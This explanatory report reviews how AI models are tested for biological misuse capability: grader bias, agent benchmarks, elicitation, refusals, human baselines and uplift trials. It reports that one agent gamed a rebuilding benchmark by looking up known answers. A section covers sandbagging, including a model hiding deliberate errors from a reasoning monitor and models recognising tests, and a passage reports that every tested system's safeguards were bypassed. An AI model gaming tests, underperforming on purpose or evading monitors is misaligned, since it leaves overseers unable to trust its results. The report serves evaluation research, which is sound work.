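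Scores come in whole numbers, so the framework also estimates a series of cut-points on the hidden scale. If c is the cut-point between a 4 and a 5, the probability that an answer scores 5 or more is

1 / (1 + e^(c − φ))

Suppose β₀ and c are both 0, β₁ is −0.5, and the answer comes from a model of average quality. Then φ is 0.5 when the human marks it and −0.5 when the automated grader does. The human would give the answer 5 or more 62% of the time, and the automated grader only 38%. On a long-form task, that difference alone would determine whether most of a model's answers counted as feasible.

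Researchers can also add a separate weight for each pairing of grader and model to check whether a grader favours models from its own family. They can add a term for answer length to check whether long answers get higher marks than they deserve, and another to check whether a grader is unusually harsh on particular questions. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a shorter account of the framework, lists favouring related models and favouring long answers among the biases that earlier studies had found. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen had found no evidence that AISI's graders favoured their own answers, unlike some of those studies, which used more subjective marking.

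The framework produces a range of plausible values for each weight, so a researcher can see when there are too few answers to estimate it well. It can also calculate how well the graders would have agreed if all had been equally strict. In one example, most of the disagreement came from one side marking consistently lower. Alpha was below zero, which suggests very poor agreement, but it rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed the average difference between graders.

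All of these examples use simulated data. They show that the method can find biases its designers put there, but they don't measure how biased AISI's graders are. The framework also uses human marks as its standard. It could have measured quite precisely how far the petunia grader's marks differed from the experts', but someone would still have had to decide whether the experts were right to insist on the missing name.

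### Agents that do biology on a computer

Some laboratory work starts with steps that a model can carry out by itself, given the right software. Evaluators test these steps with agents.

In its 2025 tests, AISI had models design plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use routinely. AISI told the model which entries to fetch from an online database in the easier version, but left it to work out what it needed in the harder one. By 2025, models could find the right DNA sequences even from general instructions, but they struggled to complete a whole design. AISI nevertheless thinks such help might shorten the work from weeks to days. That seems possible if a person with some training finishes the design, though the tests didn't include such a person.

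When a task produces a computer file, an ordinary program can check it, so evaluators don't need a language model as a judge. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) used this method for three tasks that combine biology with programming. Most of the researchers work at SecureBio, the non-profit that writes biology tests, and one works at Active Site. They ran eight models ten times on each task and gave partial credit for each requirement met. They also collected 175 hours of work from human experts, who had doctorates in biology or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming.

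| Kind of task | Experts' average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA design by a well-documented method | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Program for a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Problem with no published method | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

The scores run from 0 to 1. The models did best on tasks where the literature already describes what to do, and less well when they had to devise their own approach. The researchers withheld the prompt for the unpublished problem because of the risk of misuse.

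The scores leave out refused attempts, which makes the models harder to compare. Three of the newest models refused the unpublished problem every time and a fourth refused more than 90% of the time, so the range in the last row covers only four models. Claude Opus 4.6 got the perfect score in DNA design, but it had refused more than half of its attempts.

The experts' averages are also less reliable than 175 hours of work might suggest. On the unpublished problem, the weakest of the four models scored 0.39, far above the experts' average of 0.22, but was only in the 54th percentile of the 13 experts. Six experts must have scored at least 0.39, and the other seven must have scored close to zero to bring the average down to 0.22. The average in the table therefore combines people who could do the task with people who made almost no progress.

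Liu and colleagues suspect that having to program was one reason the experts did not score higher. An expert would normally design DNA with a dedicated program or by hand, but the task required code, and several experts made coding mistakes. They had up to five hours for each task, were paid $200 for each one they finished, and got no feedback between tasks. The researchers think that feedback and familiar tools would have raised the scores. The models clearly outperformed biologists working in an unfamiliar way, but it is less clear how they would compare with the same biologists using their usual methods.

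The researchers also tested one of the three tasks in a laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a model released in 2025, wrote programs for a robot that joined pieces of DNA from a commercial kit. A person sent the model photographs of the robot and told it where the liquids were. When a program wouldn't run, the person pasted in the error message and asked for a correction. All three attempts produced the right DNA.

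This is a better record than the models had in simulation. The researchers attribute this to the models often not checking their programs in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory someone kept reporting errors until the program ran. The check shows that a good answer on this task can work in practice, but three attempts with one model and one kit cannot show how often it would, and they provide no evidence about the other two tasks.

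### Rebuilding scientific software

The most recent of these tests measures whether an agent can rebuild a tool from a description of it. Biologists increasingly rely on specialised AI programs, for example to design proteins. Some developers keep these programs private, either to sell them or because they could be misused. Keeping a program private protects it less than they hope if an agent can rebuild it from a published paper.

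*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of AISI and SecureBio published in October, gave agents three programs to rebuild. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the training data and no internet access. Agents had the full scientific paper in half of the attempts and only the abstract in the other half. A separate computer that the agent could not reach then tested the result on unseen data. The score is the copy's performance as a percentage of the original program's on the same measure.

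The table gives the average of three attempts with the full paper. The programs range from the simplest, a commercial tool for designing molecules, to the most complex, RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 are models that anyone can download.

| Agent | Commercial tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7 | 109.5 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5 | 90.5 | 99.6 (by lookup) |
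| Kimi K3 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.9 | 76.7 | 18.2 |

In all six of its attempts at the hardest program, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted code that looked up known protein structures and returned them, instead of rebuilding the program. Between 86% and 98% of its results were nearly identical to entries in a public database. Its near-perfect score was therefore little evidence that it could rebuild the program. The researchers noticed because they examined the results as well as the score, and they counted the attempts as failures.

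Claude Opus 5 reached 60% on its best attempt at the same program, but nearly all of its proteins lacked a common structural feature that the original's proteins had. The lack of this feature may have made a high score easier to get. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that no agent clearly succeeded.

They also ran the original developers' code under the same limits, and for RFdiffusion3 it scored zero. The time and computing power may not have been enough for anyone, so the agents' failure doesn't show that they lacked the ability. For ProteinMPNN, the original code reached 89%, which Claude Opus 5 beat comfortably. A score above 100 doesn't mean that an agent built a better program, because the agent had worked towards a single measure that the original developers had less reason to pursue.

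Some of the success may have come from memory, since the papers and code for ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3 were public before the models' training ended. A language model read the records of all 72 attempts and found clear signs of recall in seven and possible signs in another 17. Most of these involved ProteinMPNN, the oldest of the three. Direct copying seems to have been limited. In the group of ProteinMPNN attempts with the most overlap, an average of 6.3% of the text matched the original code.

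An attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the program. At that price, the result for the commercial tool matters to its owners, whose code has never been public. But that tool's score covers one function and measures whether the designed molecules are chemically valid, which is a much weaker standard than usefulness.

### When a test stops separating models

In the table above, the column for the commercial tool is almost useless for comparing agents, because all four averages lie between 99 and 101, although the same agents range from 77 to 110 on ProteinMPNN. Evaluators call such a test saturated. Saturation also makes it hard to tell whether the full paper helps an agent more than the abstract does. On ProteinMPNN, agents given the full paper scored 7.7 points higher on average than those given the abstract. On the commercial tool they scored 1.1 points lower, which may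 mean only that there was no room left to improve.

Many older biology tests are in this condition. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests, and that two of the three it examined most closely were largely saturated. A member of SecureBio's AI team called many of the field's tests "pretty much saturated" in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. The robot task in ABC-Bench is also becoming saturated, since two models have perfect scores on it.

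A model can beat every human expert on a test that is far from saturated. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a model that OpenAI released to a limited group on 26 June 2026. The model outscored every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, but it got only about 54% on the virology test, 60% on the molecular biology test, and 68% on World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. On World-Class Bio it scored about nine points higher than OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.5, so the test could still measure a difference between the two models.

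SecureBio had already found in April that GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on those tests, so comparing its successor with experts adds no information. The scores themselves are still informative, because the nine-point gain on World-Class Bio shows that the newer model has more knowledge.

A test can also saturate below 100%. If the marking guidance is wrong for one question in ten, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%, and a more capable model will score no higher. When scores level off at 90%, evaluators have to read the answers marked wrong to find out whether the models or the guidance are wrong. Fewer experts will be able to judge this as models become more capable than the people who write the guidance.

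Evaluators can respond by writing harder questions, as SecureBio did with World-Class Bio. But AISI wants its questions to resemble those of the people it worries about, and a beginner is unlikely to ask something that only a handful of specialists could answer. A test that hard can still rank the strongest models long after they can all answer a beginner's questions.

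## How evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability

A low score can also be misleading. If someone asks a chatbot why a loaf is flat without saying what went into it, a useless answer could mean that the chatbot knows little about bread or that the question was too vague, and the score would be the same in both cases. Evaluators therefore try to get the best performance a model is capable of, a process they call elicitation. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the elicitation was thorough.

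### Why a model may fail a task it could do

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from October 2025, examines why agents fail. AISI ran agents based on nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks and analysed the 6,390 records of their attempts as well as the pass rates. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several gave up easily on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages included a statement that the task was impossible with the information provided. Two agents used their software tools in fewer than half of their turns, although AISI had told them to use one every turn.

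A pass rate counts all of these as failures, along with any caused by bugs in the test. A user with better software or more patience might have got further with the same models. The percentages come from cybersecurity and may be quite different in biology, where some models refuse far more often.

### Five ways to get more out of a model

In October 2024, the AI Security Institute listed five kinds of elicitation. In prompt engineering, evaluators change what they give the model, such as the wording of a question or the documents that come with it, so that it doesn't fail because a request was badly framed. They also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's answers are, to find what works best. They fine-tune the model by training it further on the kind of task in the test, which indicates what it could do if someone specialised it. They add scaffolds, software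 that gives the model tools or repeated attempts, to see what it could do as part of a larger system. Finally, they try to get past the model's safeguards, which can hide an ability it still has.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which these methods matched the performance gain from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. In AISI's own cybersecurity tests, two weeks of work on one model's scaffold raised the model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. With the new scaffold, the model needed about 13% as much output text to reach a 25% success rate as it did with a basic one.

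The best method varies between models. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that some models improved a lot when the prompt included worked examples, while others were sensitive to temperature. AISI therefore adjusts its methods for each model, and spends more time on a model if it comes from an unfamiliar developer or early results suggest it could beat the previous best. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but it makes comparisons between models less fair, because a model that looks strong at first gets more help and its lead may grow partly as a result.

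### Guarding against scores that are too high

Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. Evaluators could get a perfect score by putting the answers in the prompt, but that score wouldn't measure the model's ability. A subtler mistake is to try many prompts on the same questions and report the best result. Suppose 50 prompts are equally good, and with each of them the model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. On a test of 100 questions, the best-scoring prompt would probably get about 71% by chance. On 100 new questions, its expected score would be 60%.

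AISI therefore uses separate tasks for development and for the final test. For its short questions, it takes worked examples from one set, chooses the best methods on a second, and calculates the model's score on a third. In the example above, the score on the third set would show that the 71% was luck.

The July 2025 protocol applies the same kind of discipline to elicitation experiments across AISI. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising them, because methods were inconsistent and often didn't transfer from one model or task to another. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and the protocol is a checklist that covers both.

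In the scientific part, AISI tells researchers to establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They need the baseline because a new scaffold's score means little without a simpler set-up's score to compare it with. Researchers also have to allow for differences between development and test tasks, and keep test information from leaking into development. They report their results in a common format, including methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't waste time on them. The craft part covers fixing severe failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might improve performance. AISI expects its advice on the more intuitive parts to keep changing.

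Developers often publish too little about how they try to draw out a model's full ability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' model reports with the STREAM reporting standard and found that all of them covered some items less well, including detailed lists of elicitation conditions. Without such a list, readers can't tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a quick test.

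### Refusals and helpful-only models

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run filters that block such requests or the answers to them. A refusal usually earns no marks, so a model that refuses a question it could answer can get the same score as one that couldn't answer it.

For this reason, AISI asks developers for a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse requests, as well as the version they plan to release. It also asks to be able to turn the other safeguards on and off. SecureBio makes a similar request in its published principles for testing models, and promises to state in its public reports when it thinks its access was inadequate.

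Disabling a model's content filters is not enough to measure its full ability, because the model itself may still refuse. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had disabled its biological content filters, but the version planned for launch still refused one of the agent tasks outright. The helpful-only version attempted the same task and got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on it. Testing only the launch version would not have shown whether the model could do the task.

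Evaluators without a helpful-only model can adjust the scores instead. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's original scores on the four biology tests for the High level, and the scores the model would have received if every refusal or deliberately limited answer had counted as correct.

| Test | Original score | Refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
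| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changed the result of only the third test, where Astra went from almost 17 points below the mark to 10 above it. Astra also refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so someone who saw only the original scores might have thought OpenAI's models were getting worse at biology. OpenAI attributed the increase in refusals mostly to its safety training.

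The 90% is an upper limit, since Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. SecureBio instead scores only the questions the model attempted, as AISI also does for its short questions. Scored this way, Astra would get about 86% on the third test, if none of the refused answers had earned marks. But this method is accurate only if the model would do as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, and the refused questions may be harder or different in other ways.

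Evaluators don't need such assumptions if they test a helpful-only model, as OpenAI did in its tests for the Critical level. On the test of predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the standard version 0.40, both below the threshold of 0.60. The helpful-only version did slightly better than the standard one on two other prediction tests but still fell below the thresholds. Refusals therefore don't seem to explain Astra's low scores at this level.

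Outside testers often have only the public version of a model. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. When the biology software company LatchBio tested a later public version, Fable 5.1, the model refused nearly every task in its biosecurity set. On a general test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluators had to analyse those tasks separately because the older model had produced some or all of the answers.

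Such results show fairly well what someone gets by simply asking the public version, but safeguards can fail. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and that the answers were then almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. A developer therefore needs to know what its model can do without safeguards, even if it never plans to release the model that way.

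### What AISI may still be missing

AISI doesn't think its tests draw out everything a model can do. In 2024 it wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated attacker might achieve. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* again says, in its limitations section, that AISI may be underestimating models, particularly where someone is trying hard to misuse them. It gives three reasons: AISI often can't fine-tune the models, doesn't use as much computing power as it could while a model is answering, and doesn't always build a special scaffold.

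The lack of fine-tuning is probably the hardest of these limitations to fix, because AISI can build a scaffold or pay for more computing power on its own but needs the developer's permission to train a company's private model. Some attackers wouldn't have this limitation, since anyone can fine-tune a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

In mid-2026, AISI returned to the question of computing power with *More compute, more capability*. It gave agents increasing budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably complete tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it could complete tasks that take about four hours. AISI concluded that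 a test with a fixed budget can seriously underestimate an agent's ability, and that the error tends to be larger for newer models, which make better use of extra tokens.

The study covered cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic questions and health, but not biological misuse. The results varied between subjects, and on a health test every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. If so, a larger budget should help more with biology done on a computer, such as rebuilding scientific software, than with writing a protocol, which the model can't try out in a laboratory. The cybersecurity figures may therefore not apply to both kinds of task.

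AISI now tests leading models with several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives an informative result. By mid-November 2026, AISI had not published a second *Trends Report* or a newer elicitation protocol, so it has not updated its admission about fine-tuning and scaffolds in either kind of document.

### What a specialist gets and what an ordinary user gets

A score that specialists reached after two weeks of preparation doesn't measure what a beginner would get from a chatbot. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen wrote that AISI would ideally repeat its elicitation for each kind of user, with only the tools and techniques that user could realistically have. In practice, AISI did it once with the widest range of methods that seemed likely to help, which they described as a compromise.

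By drawing out a model's full ability, evaluators can estimate what a highly skilled person could get from it. They need this estimate to judge whether anyone could get dangerous help, and therefore whether they can rule out that the model has reached a capability threshold. If the model fails even with a specialist's help, a beginner is unlikely to succeed with it. The estimate may also give early warning of what beginners will be able to do, because companies often build specialists' techniques into later products. In 2026, for example, a beginner can use web search and software tools that only a specialist could have connected to a model a few years earlier.

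To estimate how much a model would help the many people who have no special skill with AI, evaluators need to test it the way those people would use it. They might use questions written by beginners, leave the safeguards on and add no special scaffold. This would still not measure what people do with the answers, and some trials have found that novices using a model do worse than the model alone.

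The 2025 protocol treats the two estimates as ends of a range. AISI writes that attackers differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. An experienced biologist who writes simple prompts may therefore get more from a model than a programmer with an elaborate scaffold. A single score can't represent both people, so evaluators should report which kind of user their test was meant to imitate.

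### Models that underperform on purpose

All of this assumes the model is trying to do well. A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Evaluators can see and count open refusals, but a sandbagging model gives a wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that models could follow instructions to do badly on dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones. Even freely downloadable models several generations behind the best could do so subtly. AISI had not found a model doing this without being told to. It used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no stated intention to underperform in the models' written reasoning. In a few cases, however, a model detected that it was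 being tested and behaved differently.

This is reassuring only if the monitor would have detected sandbagging. AISI had tried two approaches to detection: monitors that read a model's answers and reasoning, and probes, small programs trained to recognise signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. With small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. With a larger model on a more complex task, both became less accurate. One likely reason is that models make more genuine mistakes on hard tasks, and the monitors sometimes flagged these as sandbagging.

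OpenAI reported more worrying results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. When OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time but caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag secretly. AISI's tests for the same report were consistent with this. Astra followed instructions about what to include in its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

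The models in these experiments were following instructions, so the results show that Astra can hide sandbagging but give no reason to think it chose to do so on the biology tests. OpenAI attributed the gap between original and adjusted scores on those tests to refusals. But the company can no longer rely on Astra's written reasoning to rule out sandbagging, which weakens the evidence from every low score, including those on the tests for the Critical level. Testing a helpful-only model doesn't solve the problem, because removing the training to refuse wouldn't necessarily remove a tendency to underperform.

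Models also increasingly recognise tests. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length, though the figure isn't specific to biology. The danger is that a model able to recognise a test could behave differently during it than after release. Recognising a test doesn't lower a score by itself, and can even raise it, as when the name of a setting gave away part of the answer in OpenAI's protein test.

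Researchers study how to recover hidden abilities by building models that underperform unless the prompt contains a password. They know such a model's full ability, so they can check whether a method recovers it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews this work and notes that probes vary in accuracy from model to model and have trouble recognising kinds of deception they weren't trained on. Some recovery methods involve further training, which requires fine-tuning access that AISI often doesn't have.

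## Choosing the people a model is compared with

People can score below their ability too, because they are rushed, bored or using unfamiliar tools. This affects how dangerous a model looks, since a score of 61% on a biology test means little without people's scores to compare it with.

Evaluators can compare a model with experts who take the same test, or compare people who have the model with a control group.

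A comparison with experts supports a claim about the model, such as that it answers these questions better than the average biologist with a PhD. That matters for misuse because a beginner who knows no biologists could ask the model instead. The AI Security Institute (AISI) made this link when it wrote that, until mid-2025, models' answers to its image-based questions were far worse than the advice of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. But a comparison with experts doesn't show whether a beginner would ask the right question or use the answer correctly.

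A comparison with a control group can show whether a model helps people do a task. For example, AISI found that the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a model as for a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is direct evidence of uplift in a written task, but it doesn't show how either group would compare with experts.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, made both comparisons on the same tests. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49% and experts 33%, but beginners with access to models scored only 25%. On this test, then, models outscored experts without enabling beginners to match them. On a test about human pathogens, however, beginners with models scored 41%, about the same as the models alone, while experts scored 31% and beginners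 with only the internet 10%.

### AISI's expert scores

AISI publishes most of its biology and chemistry results as a percentage above or below the experts' average score. In biology, the experts averaged 38%, so the best model's 60% lead means it scored about 61%, not 98%. In 2022, models were about 40% below the experts, a score of about 23%.

The same lead can mean different things on different tests. On the chemistry questions, where experts averaged 48%, a score of 61% would be only 27% higher than theirs. The experts' average also limits how large a lead can get, as the last column shows.

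| AISI test | Experts' average | Lead of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 163% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | 108% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | 127% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | 163% |
| Image-based task A | 42% | 138% |
| Image-based task B | 48% | 108% |
| Image-based task C | 64% | 56% |

AISI does not name the three image-based tasks. On task C, no model could ever be 60% above the experts, however good it was.

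For the two main question sets, the experts were people with doctorates in relevant areas of biology or chemistry, or professionals whom AISI considered equivalent. AISI gives the example of someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know a lot about which research is dangerous without having worked in a laboratory recently, and many of the questions are about laboratory work. AISI's description doesn't give the proportion of policy specialists, so readers can't tell whether they lowered the experts' average score.

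### What changes a human score

In October 2024, the AI Security Institute listed the choices that evaluators face when they set a human baseline: whether participants can use the internet, how long they have, whether they have an incentive to do well, and whether to check that they are paying attention. Evaluators also decide how much expertise participants should have, which depends on the risk model.

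Each choice can change the result. Experts who have little time and must work from memory may miss answers they would otherwise have found, and a model may outscore them only because of those limits. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. An expert with a hard problem at work would normally have longer and could ask a colleague. The 33% therefore measures what experts can do quickly and alone.

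*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard, treats this as the human version of elicitation. Evaluators who give people too little time, poor tools or no reason to try will get a baseline that is too low, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. The standard asks for three kinds of information about any human baseline:

- how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how the evaluators recruited them
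- how well they did, with a measure of uncertainty, and how their test differed from the model's
- how much time they had and used, what resources they could use, and what motivated them

*STREAM (ChemBio)* draws much of this from a 2025 paper on human baselines by Wei and colleagues. According to the standard, that paper recommends calculating in advance how many people a baseline needs, and warns that evaluators sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare.

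The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares a model's score on the human pathogen test with a mark of 31%, which is above the median score of the expert biologists who took the test. But each expert answered only questions chosen to suit their specialty, while the model answered questions from every specialty. This favours the experts, so the comparison understates the performance of a model that beats them. The model and any one expert also answered different sets of questions, and some specialties may have had easier questions than others.

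Under the standard, evaluators can leave out a human baseline if they explain why. For example, testing people might be illegal or too expensive, or earlier models might already have scored far above experts. Evaluators then need another way to interpret the score. In the standard's invented example, eight biosecurity specialists discuss the test over three rounds and agree on which scores would be moderately or highly concerning. This method relies on the specialists' judgement, but it connects a score to a level of concern. Comparing a model with an expert average doesn't do this, because a model that beats the average biologist isn't necessarily dangerous.

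### Too few experts, or the wrong ones

*STREAM (ChemBio)* also sets out the main objections to many existing baselines. Small groups give unreliable averages, which has been a frequent problem in machine learning, and the word "expert" is so vague that it could cover people whose knowledge has little to do with the threat.

ABC-Bench, SecureBio's set of agent tasks, is well suited to testing both complaints because its designers describe their experts in unusual detail. Between 9 and 13 people completed each task. The nine who programmed the laboratory robot averaged 0.20 out of 1, and with so few people the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about zero to 0.4. Yet the weakest model averaged 0.51, and on the other two tasks the weakest model also scored above the top of the experts' interval. The small number of experts therefore doesn't explain the models' lead.

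A bigger problem is that the experts had to write code instead of using their usual tools. Liu and colleagues were careful in other ways. They checked the experts' CVs and required at least a year's experience of molecular biology as well as the programming experience. They paid only for reasonable effort, and the experts reported using most of their five hours. To catch experts using AI, the researchers used screenshots from the hiring platform and compared the experts' answers with models' answers. They also corrected simple typing errors in the experts' code before scoring it.

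In reply to the criticism, they write that nobody agrees on who counts as an expert, that they tested one reasonable definition, and that other groups would score differently. They claim only that models can match or beat many members of a group expected to do well, and the evidence supports this claim.

How much a poor baseline matters depends on how it is used. If a developer adds safeguards whenever a model beats the experts, a baseline that is too low will make the developer act too early, which costs money and inconveniences legitimate users. A baseline that is too high is worse, because a model could become dangerous before the developer adds safeguards. Evaluators who can't find ideal experts may reasonably prefer a baseline that is too low, as long as they don't present the result as proof of superhuman ability.

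*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a paper from Los Alamos, argues that small studies with a control group should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, instead of using statistics to decide whether uplift occurred. In its view, regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes or no. A handful of volunteers is enough to discover that a model misleads people about their equipment, which a success rate alone would hide. But so small a group can't show how much the model helps on average, and a developer also needs some idea of that to decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

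### What the control group can use

People in a control group still need something to work with. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, six of them about biology. Some studies gave the control group only internet search or other tools without AI, while others gave it access to human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, so the measured benefit of an assistant depends on which older tools the control group keeps.

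A control group with only the internet shows what people gain compared with a world without AI models, while one with last year's model shows what they gain from the latest release. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can give very different answers. Suppose 20 in 100 beginners bake a risen loaf with a search engine. The first chatbot raises this to 25, and the next three raise it to 31, 39 and 49. If testers compare each chatbot only with the tool before it, they will find a modest increase of about 25% each time, even though the success rate more than doubles between the search engine and the last chatbot.

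One interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly warns that judging models only against other models can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which ever more capable comparison models hide how capable the new one is. AISI sometimes uses other leading models as its baseline, so its results could have this problem if it did not also compare models with people.

Internet-only control groups can become outdated as fewer people work without AI, and Paskov and colleagues warn that an outdated comparison may no longer reflect realistic conditions. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it would add to the help people can already get from existing models, which would remain available even if the new one were withheld. But a government that wants to know how much AI has changed the overall danger needs a comparison with people working without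 AI.

The two largest recent studies of beginners in biology both used internet-only control groups but enforced the restriction differently. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out its AI summaries. The researchers recorded every use of a model on their own platform, but could not rule out that participants had used one elsewhere. They thought this unlikely because most of those who took the written tests worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good results, and so had little reason to cheat. Without a bonus, however, participants also had less reason to try hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends strong incentives for people who provide a baseline, though a bonus would encourage cheating as well as effort.

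Active Site controlled access more tightly in its laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, on the network and on the laptops it provided. People in the control group could read online forums but could not post on them or use email or messaging to get help. In a survey at the end, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI tools. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The true number may have been higher, since the survey relied on people admitting that they had broken the rules. For this reason, some practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend an "amnesty" after a study, so that participants can confess without penalty and researchers can exclude their data.

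Neither study can show how much a single new model adds, because neither had a control group using an older model and participants in both got access to new models partway through. In the laboratory trial, GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Hong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of having access to the leading models of mid-2025, whichever ones participants chose to use.

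The right control group also depends on which threshold the trial is meant to inform. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many thresholds don't specify whether the people in the comparison already have AI. Two of the companies' thresholds do name a comparison. OpenAI's Tier 2 refers to the tools of 2021, so a control group without AI is a fairly good match, although its members will read some web pages written with AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to the best AI models of 2023. An internet-only control group would probably overstate a model's progress towards that threshold, because the 2023 models could already give some of the help being measured.

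## Trials in which people plan and answer questions with AI help

Most trials that compare people with and without a model ask them to write something, such as a plan, a protocol or an answer to a difficult question. Written work is quicker and cheaper to arrange than laboratory work, and experts can grade it without knowing who had the model. The earliest of these trials found no significant effect, while several recent ones found large effects. The models improved greatly over that time, but the trials also changed.

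### The first two trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes RAND's trial of two language models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers each played attackers in one of four invented scenarios. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had one of the models as well.

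Four specialists scored the plans for biology and four others scored them for practicality, both from 1 to 9. The final score was the square root of the product of the two scores, so a plan that got 9 for one and 1 for the other would score 3, instead of the 5 that an ordinary average would give.

The teams with a model averaged 3.30, and those without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide 64% of the time. But with so few teams, the results are compatible with the models having any effect from lowering the average score by slightly more than one point to raising it by slightly less than one.

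Refusals also affected the result. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet and worked much as the control group did. The other model answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The trial therefore provides little evidence of what either model could have done without safeguards.

Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. RAND added three teams with a model to one scenario. Two knew little about biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was highly experienced with language models and scored 5.24, the best result in the trial. However, fewer judges scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores. After reading the team's chat records, Mouton and colleagues concluded that its skill with models didn't explain the result.

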